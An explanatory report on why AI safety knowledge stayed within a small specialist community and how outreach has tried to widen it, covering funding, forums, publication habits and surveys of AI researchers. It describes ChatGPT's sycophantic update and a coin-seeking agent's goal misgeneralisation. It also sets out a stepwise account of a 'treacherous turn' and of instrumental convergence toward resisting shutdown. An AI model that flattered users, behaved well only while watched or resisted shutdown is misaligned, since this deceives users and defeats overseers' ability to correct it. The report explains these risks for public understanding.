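# Why AI safety knowledge is concentrated among specialists, and the outreach that has tried to widen it

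## AI safety, its specialists and the people outside it

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. It includes technical research, such as testing a system for dangerous abilities before its release, and policy work, such as drafting rules for developers. Organised work on AI safety began about twenty-five years ago, and for most of that time its literature was written largely by a few hundred people at most, many of whom knew each other. Legislators, judges, company managers and ordinary users now make decisions to which that literature is relevant. In this report, a specialist is someone who works on AI safety or follows its literature closely, and outreach is any deliberate attempt to inform or involve people who are not specialists.

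### Basic concepts

An AI system can do things its makers did not intend even when nobody attacks or misuses it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter people. ChatGPT also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Users commonly give such feedback through the thumbs-up button under a reply. People like to hear that they are right, so a model trained to win their approval can learn to flatter them as well as help them.

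Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The flattering chatbot was a small failure of alignment, because its training used approval as a measure of helpfulness and flattery won approval without being helpful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of a government summit, calls this kind of failure goal misspecification. It also describes how misalignment can arise when the goal is specified correctly. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The training data fitted two goals equally well, getting the coin and going to that spot, and the agent learned the wrong one.

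An AI system may be aligned with the intentions of one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A system that helps a fraudster commit fraud is aligned with its user but harms other people, so alignment is only a part of safety.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reason that this would require a system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity, such as access to cloud computing. Some of the experts they cite expect that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. An existential risk from AI is a risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Much of the writing on this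 risk concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how AI is built and used.

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a broad definition that covers any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They observe that people in the field often treat those topics as marginal and describe their goal in terms of catastrophes that future systems might cause. Much of the work on present harms takes place in the neighbouring field of AI ethics. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces how both fields took shape from the mid-2010s, and how AI safety later widened to include governance and the study of whole systems,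 partly in response to critics. The definition matters for outreach because a voter who worries about AI and jobs, or about faked videos, already cares about AI safety in the broad sense but may never have heard of the narrow one.

### From a mailing list to government offices

Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of computing, both raised the possibility that machines might escape human control. The organised field began on the internet half a century later. The first email on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and existential risk, went out in February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That July, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose first aim was to build safe advanced AI. The institute turned only later to the dangers such a system would pose,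 and Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, could not determine when. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012.

Most of AI safety's early readers and recruits came from two communities. LessWrong is a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in the late 2000s for people who want to reason more accurately, often called rationalists. Many alignment researchers still publish there. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its members at first concentrated on causes such as malaria nets and deworming, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts, and took up the risks of AI early, when few other donors would. *Field building and the epistemic culture of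 AI safety* argues that these overlapping communities merged into one "epistemic community", a group with common values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold it together.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to more readers. It came out as neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, were beginning to succeed at tasks that earlier programs had failed at, and Burden dates the field's modern period from when the two coincided. Universities opened research centres, including Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016, and developers such as DeepMind and OpenAI employed safety researchers. Non-profits followed, including Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests the most advanced models. Much of the non-profits' money comes from donors with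 ties to effective altruism. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication it also funds.

Governments were the last to get involved. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and other countries copied them. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes these institutes as technical bodies inside government that evaluate advanced systems. Their remits have since diverged. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that South Korea's institute includes loss of control among its subjects, while the American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, deals mainly with cybersecurity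 and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Union has an AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

AI safety is still a small profession. Organisations with a declared interest in it had an estimated full-time staff of about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Most of the rise was in policy, governance and advocacy, which grew from about 100 people to about 500, though the later figure probably also reflects a fuller list of organisations. Both totals omit people who do safety research in ordinary university departments and include some staff of broad institutes who mostly study other things. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) gave a lower estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Working from a rough estimate of company staffing, Olson suggested that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single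 transatlantic flight.

Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted work at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Even allowing for links that the search missed, most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside those organisations and funders. They have mainly worked on technical problems, namely how to see inside a model, how to train it to behave and how to make it resist attack. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 34 dealt with scheming and deception by AI systems and 26 with policy and governance.

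### Three audiences

"People outside the field" can mean at least three groups, and an effort that suits one may be useless for another.

Far more AI researchers work on other subjects than on safety. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counted roughly 1.6 million American job postings for AI development since 2010, which gives an idea of the scale, though not a count of people. Researchers outside safety know how developers train a model, often better than the safety specialists who want to persuade them. They may lack familiarity with the arguments about future systems, or a reason to take them seriously. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought AI safety "very fringe".

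Many of the open questions about AI fall within the competence of non-technical professionals, such as lawyers, economists, journalists, civil servants and legislators, whose expertise is outside computing. These questions include who should pay when an AI agent causes damage, particularly if several agents from different companies were involved, and whether a system that nobody can fully test should be permitted to operate part of an energy grid. Bengio and colleagues list both liability and permissions among the problems that policymakers face. A lawyer can work on liability without knowing how to train a model, but she does need to know that a developer cannot fully predict what a trained model will do, because a good deal of negligence law depends on what a defendant could have foreseen.

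The general public decides less directly, through votes, purchases, complaints and sometimes panels that a government or company convenes. Its members have less time for the subject and no professional duty to follow it. In their review, Bengio and colleagues list public education, audits and incident plans among the measures that might help societies withstand harm from AI, but they found little concrete evidence on whether any of these measures work. Even without that evidence, OpenAI committed $50 million to a group of causes that included AI literacy and public understanding.

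The groups overlap, since a legislator is also a member of the public and may have watched the same alarming video as everyone else. They differ in what their members are in a position to do. A video that brings a million viewers to the subject may irritate a machine-learning researcher who notices a mistake in it, and a civil servant will not learn from it which clause of a draft law to change.

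### Five things outreach can change

Organisers often describe their goal as "raising awareness". That phrase covers several different results, and each calls for its own measurement.

| Outcome | Meaning | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Having heard of an idea | Ask whether the person has come across the term "AI alignment" |
| Understanding | Being able to explain the idea or apply it to a new case | Ask why a chatbot trained on user ratings might start to flatter |
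| Attitude | Holding a view about it | Ask how worried the person is about loss of control |
| Salience | Ranking the issue high or low against other issues | Ask which problems matter most to the person's vote |
| Action | Doing something as a result | Check whether the person wrote to a representative, changed jobs or amended a bill |

The steps in the table are only loosely connected, so reaching one does not necessarily lead to the next. Someone who has seen several films about murderous robots has certainly heard that AI might threaten humanity, but may have concluded that the danger lies in machines that hate us, even though neither the coin-seeking agent nor the flattering chatbot hated anyone.

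Understanding the argument for AI risk also doesn't determine how worried someone will be. The best evidence is that specialists who have studied loss of control for years, and know the subject well, still range from those who think it implausible to those who fear extinction. Even a course that teaches the argument perfectly can leave some students less worried than before. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the organisers wanted to inform people or recruit them, which they do not always make clear.

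Attitudes to AI are hard to distinguish from its salience, partly because of how surveys are done. A question about AI brings the subject to mind, and a respondent can easily answer "very concerned". The same person may name rents, hospitals and immigration, but not AI, when asked without prompting what the government should deal with first. Politicians have more reason to attend to that second answer.

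People need an opportunity to act as well as a motive. A voter may care a great deal but have no bill to support. A mid-career engineer may decide to move into safety research, then discover that many training fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. People also act without the earlier steps, as when someone signs a petition because a friend sent it, or a legislator signs a statement because a trusted colleague did. Signature counts are therefore good evidence of action but poor evidence of understanding. Video view counts don't even establish awareness, since they include people who left after a few seconds.

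### Why the results are hard to read

Most outreach reaches people who chose to take part, and this self-selection bias can make a useless programme look effective. Suppose 100 lawyers sign up for an evening course on AI policy. At the start, 40 would consider working on the subject, and a year later 60 would. The organisers report a gain of 20. But AI was in the news all year, and among 100 similar lawyers who never took the course, the number might have risen from 40 to 55. In that case, the course accounts for a gain of 5.

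The organisers need those other lawyers as a comparison group, because without one they cannot tell whether the true figure is five or twenty. A good comparison group is hard to find because lawyers who did not sign up are probably less interested to begin with, and their interest may grow more slowly regardless of what they are taught. The follow-up survey also skews the results, because satisfied participants are more likely to answer it.

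Competitive programmes select twice, once when people apply and again when the organisers choose among them. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Many of the people it admits would probably have found work in the field anyway. Comparing them with rejected applicants does not isolate the programme's effect, since the organisers rejected those applicants for a reason.

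In a randomised trial, organisers draw lots among suitable applicants to decide who takes part. The applicants who take part and those who don't therefore differ at the start only by luck, and the organisers compare the two groups afterwards. In a message test, researchers usually show different messages to randomly chosen groups, often with one group that sees nothing on the subject, and compare the responses.

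Message tests are cheap and can involve thousands of people, but they typically collect answers within minutes. They can show that a sentence about extinction changes attitudes more than one about jobs, but not whether anyone remembers it at the next election. Training courses with more applicants than places could choose participants by lottery, though organisers would then have to give up selecting the strongest candidates. A trial is harder still for a campaign aimed at a single parliament, because there is no second parliament to compare it with, its members talk to each other, and a campaigner who has secured a meeting with a minister will not decide at random whether to attend.

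## Why the knowledge stayed in a small community

Some AI safety specialists criticize their own field for keeping to itself. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what big mistakes the field had made. Eight said that it was too insular. Two of them said it dismissed AI ethics too quickly, two that it had little contact with universities, two that it neglected other disciplines, and two that its language put people off. Gillian Hadfield, for example, argued that computer scientists tend to treat "human values" as a list everyone agrees on, whereas social scientists see norms as a product of people's interactions. The only more common complaint, made by nine interviewees, was that the field relied too heavily on abstract theory.

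McLean's sample was small and chosen partly by who was easy to find. It included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which several interviewees criticised. The nine who did not mention insularity may not have disagreed with those who did, since the interviews did not all cover the same topics. But everyone McLean spoke to took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so hostility to the field does not explain the complaint about insularity.

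Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors studied the same community from outside in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They looked at four sites where its members meet and produce knowledge: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, moves on to the forums, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers there. The student encounters the arguments, chooses a career and judges new research within one community. The four sites also reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that powerful AI is near makes a safety career look urgent, and the new recruits then write papers and enter competitions.

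The study describes how these parts fit together but does not measure how much each contributes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, takes two warnings from the study, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that it risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. *Studying People to Study AI* summarises criticisms from other scholars, who argue that the field's ties to effective altruism and the rationalists made its views more uniform and shut out outsiders.

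### How far apart safety and ethics are

The only large measurement of AI safety's separation from other fields looks at its nearest neighbour, AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics, then mapped who had written with whom. 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7%.

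They also counted the co-author links separating safety researchers from ethics researchers. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of these pairs, compared with 21.5% when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors. By this measure, the gap between the two groups is real but moderate.

According to the paper's summary, 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the bridges between the two fields, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, compared with 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. A few prolific people connect most of the others in almost any network of this shape, so we can learn little about safety and ethics in particular from this result.

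The map covers only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had used the vocabulary of both fields, which suggests a less complete split than the 83.1% does. However, Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, journals and company reports, so their data over-represent safety researchers who publish at mainstream conferences and miss many of those who write mainly for each other.

### Forums in place of journals

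AI safety researchers were unusual in publishing on web forums, above all LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018. They also post preprints, papers released before peer review, but machine-learning researchers of all kinds now do this, and many treat journals as an afterthought.

Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, but few can post on it freely. According to its 2021 guide *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, between 50 and 100 members could publish without review and promote other people's posts. To join, a person needed several existing members to be excited about their work, and working on alignment for a living was not enough. Everyone else could submit a post for review or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member would promote it.

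These rules could keep people from discussing their own work on the forum. *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* came from a non-member who had co-written a post summarising 70 research papers. The forum published that post under both writers' names, but the non-member could not answer readers' comments on it. A moderator replied that the team almost never invited anyone without a long record of contributions and a good deal of trust. An outsider can build that record, but it takes time that someone with a career in law or economics has little reason to give.

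The forum's founders preferred it to a journal because posts appear at once, readers rate them in public, and newcomers can find the whole discussion in one place. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in any other field. Researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years are especially reluctant to spend that time on formatting and review.

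David Krueger, a Montreal professor, tried to persuade some of them anyway. *Publish or perish* (2023) condenses the conversations into three successive excuses. The researchers first said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, then that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and finally that they were too busy to write them and nobody wanted to. Krueger calls this a "stylized recounting" of a few conversations, so it illustrates the attitude but does not show how common it was.

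The replies to Krueger's post contain a better explanation of why sensible people might behave like this. A clear, formal paper mostly benefits strangers, who can check it and build on it, but the author has to do the work of writing it. If an author's colleagues and funders already read the forum, the author gains little from writing for anyone else. One researcher replied that aiming for conferences would halve some people's output or worse. Another reader had shown forum posts to machine-learning researchers. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that, and others couldn't tell what the posts meant.

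The field's insularity also keeps it from learning what outsiders already know. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, are frustrated that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. The barrier has fallen since Krueger wrote, at least for technical work, and more safety papers now appear at the main machine-learning conferences, though they are still of little use to legislators.

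### Linked donors and neighbouring offices

Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times more to AI safety than almost any other donor, according to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An organisation that depends on such a donor has to convince a handful of grant-makers who already know the arguments and vocabulary, whereas a researcher who applies to a national science agency usually has to convince reviewers from the wider discipline. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so few safety researchers have had practice explaining their work to such reviewers.

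Staff move between the same organisations. METR, for example, has hired from AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours, a careers service with roots in effective altruism. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the American government's AI centre. Hiring is also quicker when the recruiter knows the candidate. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that he had to vet every stranger who applied, but that with someone he knew "it's just so much easier".

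Most of these people live around San Francisco Bay or in London, and many share offices, friends and homes, so they can discuss ideas in person instead of writing them down. McLean set out to interview specialists partly because many of their opinions existed "only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations" at AI companies and shared workspaces. This is the most direct evidence that geography kept knowledge within the community, because someone in Ohio or Nairobi would not hear those conversations.

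The concentration of AI safety funding is well documented, but its effect on what outsiders know is an inference. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has blamed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers, though this is the opinion of a rival. Without its early donors, the field might have been smaller rather than more open.

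Transformer, the source for much of this account, gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving, so it has a reason to go easy on that donor. Its criticisms of the funding network therefore deserve more weight than its reassurances, such as its remark that people in the field generally seem to handle conflicts of interest in good faith.

The funding network may soon depend more on the AI industry. In September 2026, Coefficient's chief executive told Semafor (*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that the funder had already spent more than twice as much that year, across all its causes, as in all of 2025. He also discussed prospective donors from Anthropic, but denied that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation". *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) asks what will happen if an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organisations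 that are supposed to watch it.

### Unshared steps

Specialists use the term "inferential distance" to describe the difficulty of explaining their work. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* defines it as the number of steps or concepts a speaker must share with a listener before the listener can understand the main point. A biologist could easily explain the evidence for evolution to a physicist who had never heard of it, because the physicist already knows how science treats evidence.

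Yudkowsky (2007), in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, argued that people underestimate the inferential distance between themselves and their listeners. In his account, humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people who all had the same background knowledge. Someone who discovered an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis was or why they should drink water. He thought modern speakers still explain only the last step of an argument. This evolutionary explanation is a conjecture, and people could make the same mistake just from overconfidence about how easy an explanation will be.

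One of the uses that McLean lists for mechanistic interpretability gives an idea of the distance in AI safety. In a specialist's words, it might run: "We should monitor running AI systems for goal misgeneralisation and treacherous turns." An outsider would need roughly these steps:

1. Developers do not write a model's behaviour as a list of instructions. They train the model, which means adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. Nobody can open the program and read its goal.
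2. Several goals can lead to the same good behaviour in training. The agent that learned to go to a certain spot looked, for as long as the coin lay there, exactly like an agent that wanted the coin.
3. The difference appears only when circumstances change, perhaps after the model's release. This is goal misgeneralisation, and it involves no deceit.
4. A more capable system might work out that people are testing it, and that they will alter it or switch it off if they dislike what they see.
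5. Whatever its goal, such a system would have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it, and to stop when they no longer could. Specialists call that change a treacherous turn.
6. A safe system and a dangerous one could therefore get the same test results, so people would need to keep watching a system after its release and to look at what happens inside it.

Listeners who believe that programmers write goals into a model will ask why the programmers don't delete the bad one. Others, who have never considered what a system might gain by passing a test, will think of a film in which a machine suddenly turns evil. Both are reasonable reactions to the specialist's claim, and repeating it will not help.

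Even specialists who know every step of the argument disagree about its conclusion, so a speaker who attributes every objection to inferential distance (the listener's missing background knowledge) is assuming that the argument is right.

Both technical phrases and ordinary words can confuse lay readers. *Public engagement with AI* (2025) is a post by someone who studies how the public encounters science, and who follows AI researchers on social media but admits to understanding little of what they write, such as "projecting activations onto interpretable directions". The post observes that a lay reader may take "alignment" to mean making AI good or safe in general, while a researcher may have a particular mathematical problem in mind, and neither may notice the misunderstanding. This is one reader's experience, and the writer worked out parts of the post in conversation with the chatbot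 Claude.

The interviewees who complained to McLean about language meant a different vocabulary, the slang of the rationalist forums. They mentioned "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and "HPMOR", Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction. Such terms can make the field seem like a cult. One interviewee granted that shorthand spares specialists from explaining the same idea repeatedly, but thought the field used too much of it. Someone who replied to Krueger's post gave a stronger defence, arguing that climate modellers should spend most of their time talking to each other in their own terms because other people will write the popular books. For much of its history, however, AI safety had very few people to write for the public.

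### What companies allow their staff to publish

AI companies carry out a growing share of safety research and decide how much of it to release. DeepMind and OpenAI were once fairly relaxed about what employees could publish. From about 2022, as they turned their research into products, they tightened their control, according to Transformer. One former OpenAI employee remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about appearances, and researchers avoided projects they did not expect the company to let them publish.

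Such a review can distort what outsiders learn as well as limit it. A former researcher told Transformer that OpenAI set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If so, readers of the company's research would get a more favorable picture of AI than its staff had.

This evidence comes from anonymous former staff of a single company, who may have left with grievances. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and spoke under his own name, recalled being relatively insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspected that staying insulated had become harder. OpenAI has also published material that reflects badly on it, including its two accounts of the flattering chatbot, but only after it had released the faulty update to the public.

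Outsiders have had little part in shaping the companies' safety policies either. Developers of the most advanced models publish frameworks for handling severe risks. *Whose Safety?* (2026) objects that companies design these frameworks internally, without public deliberation or consultation with the communities concerned.

### The fear of starting a race

Some specialists avoided publicity on purpose. Anyone who warns that AI may become powerful enough to escape human control also announces that it may become extremely powerful, and an investor or a government may respond by trying to build it first. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), specialists hoped to prevent a disaster as quietly as possible, so that public and political attention would not set off a race towards superintelligence.

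The same fear led some of them to keep their research from other specialists. Ajeya Cotra, one of McLean's interviewees, said that researchers at places like MIRI withheld findings because sharing them might help developers build more capable systems or encourage more investment. Cotra thought this secrecy was a sign of weak results. Research that few people have seen gets little criticism, and a group with an impressive finding would be tempted to share it.

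Transformer gives one example to show that the fear was not paranoid. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* took the idea of existential risk from the rationalist forums to the bestseller lists in 2014, and the article says the book partly motivated the founding of OpenAI a year later, but gives no evidence for the link. There is better support for the looser claim that concern about safety helped motivate the founding of AI companies. McLean notes that OpenAI's founders named safety as a primary concern, that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it too careless, and that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is on record as largely motivated by safety. Five of the 17 interviewees thought it was probably bad that these three companies existed. Daniel Filan compared the situation to people deeply worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

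OpenAI's founders were technology entrepreneurs and AI researchers, so even if *Superintelligence* did influence them, their response is little evidence of what would have happened if specialists had explained the risks to teachers, judges or voters. DeepMind already existed, so some competition might have developed without the book. Another interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might even have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT made policymakers pay attention.

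Fear of a race was only one reason for keeping quiet. Three interviewees said that the field had long underrated the public and government as routes to safety. Bernardi traced this to the rationalists' mistrust of governments and dislike of consensus views. Holly Elmore, who later campaigned for a pause in AI development, suspected that people who enjoyed technical problems had persuaded themselves that only a technical solution would work. Elmore also thought that some rationalists simply did not want less clever people to join. All these motives lead to the same silence, and there is not enough evidence in the interviews or Transformer's reporting to tell them apart.

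Whatever its original merit, the argument for silence became much weaker once AI companies were openly racing. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, who had long treated public persuasion as a distraction, now try to reach as many people as they can. The commentator Anton Leicht still prefers to work through experts and officials because he fears that a mass movement would drop existential risk for more popular causes.

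## What AI researchers and the public know about AI safety

People who build AI systems often do not know the main ideas of AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Participants needed at least a year's postgraduate experience in machine learning or one accepted paper. About 10% (111 people) replied. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that also paid for the survey.

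Respondents rated their familiarity with four AI safety concepts and four machine learning concepts on a five-point scale: "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount" and "know it well". The table gives the percentage who chose one of the two lowest ratings.

| Concept | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 30% |
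| Scalable oversight | Ways to check and control AI systems that have become more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Machine-learning algorithms | Procedures by which a program learns from data | 0% | 0% |
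| Logistic regression | A standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many uncertain quantities depend on each other | 41% | 44% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that a capable enough AI system might gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal, without any malice or instinct for survival. If one company tells an AI agent to sell as many shoes as possible and another tells an agent to design a cancer drug, each agent could do more with extra money and computing power, and neither could finish its job if somebody switched it off. The argument for a treacherous turn depends on this idea.

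The paper's abstract understates how many respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the figure as 21%, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the name.

The 58% figure for scalable oversight is less surprising given that specialised terms are obscure in any field. More than 40% of the same respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, and a similar share had at most heard of Markov random fields, although Field took both terms from Stanford machine-learning courses. The alignment problem is a better indicator of how well respondents know AI safety, because it is the central problem in AI safety and popular books have been written about it. A third of respondents had at most heard of it.

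People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Just over half of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Field asked people to rate themselves instead of testing them, so the survey measures how well they recognised the vocabulary and only indirectly what they understood. True recognition among AI researchers may be lower still, because people already interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply.

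### Tools or agents

Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a misbehaving system, and that others overstated catastrophic risks. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected AI to develop self-preservation, thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and preferred to wait for AGI.

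The clusters describe which answers tended to go together, but many people gave a mix of answers from different clusters. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought these risks were generally overstated. A person can consistently believe both, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

People in the tool cluster knew fewer safety terms, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. That correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

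Safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks, explain some of this. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and about four of those trusted the off switch. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so seven of them probably answered these questions. Their average agreement about the off switch was 1.29 out of 5, too low for even one to have agreed. If all seven were among the 26, then about four of the other 19 (21%) trusted the off switch. That is still well below 41%, but it depends on the answers of about four people.

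Even a large and reliable difference would not show that reading the literature makes people worry, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Someone who expects powerful AI soon has reason both to worry and to read. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning, particularly about difficult concepts such as Markov random fields. A sceptic could use the same survey to argue that concern comes from not understanding the technology, and the data would not rule that out.

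Some respondents' doubts had little to do with vocabulary. One did not think neural networks could ever produce AGI. Another objected to a reading that extrapolated from a graph, saying the same method would eventually predict impossibly small transistors in computer chips. Only 27% of respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Progress in AI might settle whether existing methods are enough and how far away AGI is, but defining instrumental convergence will not. Field notes that breakthroughs can change experts' beliefs quickly.

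The survey included an experiment, which is better evidence about cause. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The texts were:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises the fears about alignment;
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that deals mainly with other technologies;
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of the near future;
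- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline.

Respondents' concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase could have been due to chance. The four texts had similar effects, and respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Spending a few minutes with an excerpt is also a poor substitute for knowing a literature. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that sceptical researchers only need to read the right essay. Field takes it as a sign that people hold coherent worldviews that resist change. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that many sceptics have not encountered the arguments.

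### Conversations before ChatGPT

In March 2022, before Field's survey, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their views. According to Field, Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical rather than philosophical material, written for them by other machine-learning researchers.

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, extracted the main objections from 42 transcripts of these interviews, and Field reworded the top nine as the survey's agree-or-disagree statements. Only the survey's open questions could therefore reveal objections that had become common since 2022.

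*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations that Marius Hobbhahn had while working on a PhD, mostly with other doctoral students. Some were brief chats beside a conference poster headed "AI safety introduction—questions welcome", and others were talks or long discussions. Most people were more open to the subject than Hobbhahn had expected, but many misunderstood "AI safety" to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI.

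Hobbhahn found that people disliked an alarmist tone and were less likely to take AI safety seriously if the conversation began with human extinction. Unless the speaker explained in detail how extinction could happen, they assumed the speaker wanted attention. They were more interested in technical problems, such as how to understand what happens inside a neural network or how a model behaves on data unlike its training data. Doctoral students and postdocs tended to take papers seriously, even before peer review, but not blog posts. This was a problem for AI safety researchers, who did so much of their writing on forums.

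Professors and postdocs were the most dismissive. Hobbhahn offers three explanations: their status depended on their existing research, they had more experience than the student talking to them, and they had often seen AI fall short of what was promised. However, Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors, and some of them were intrigued.

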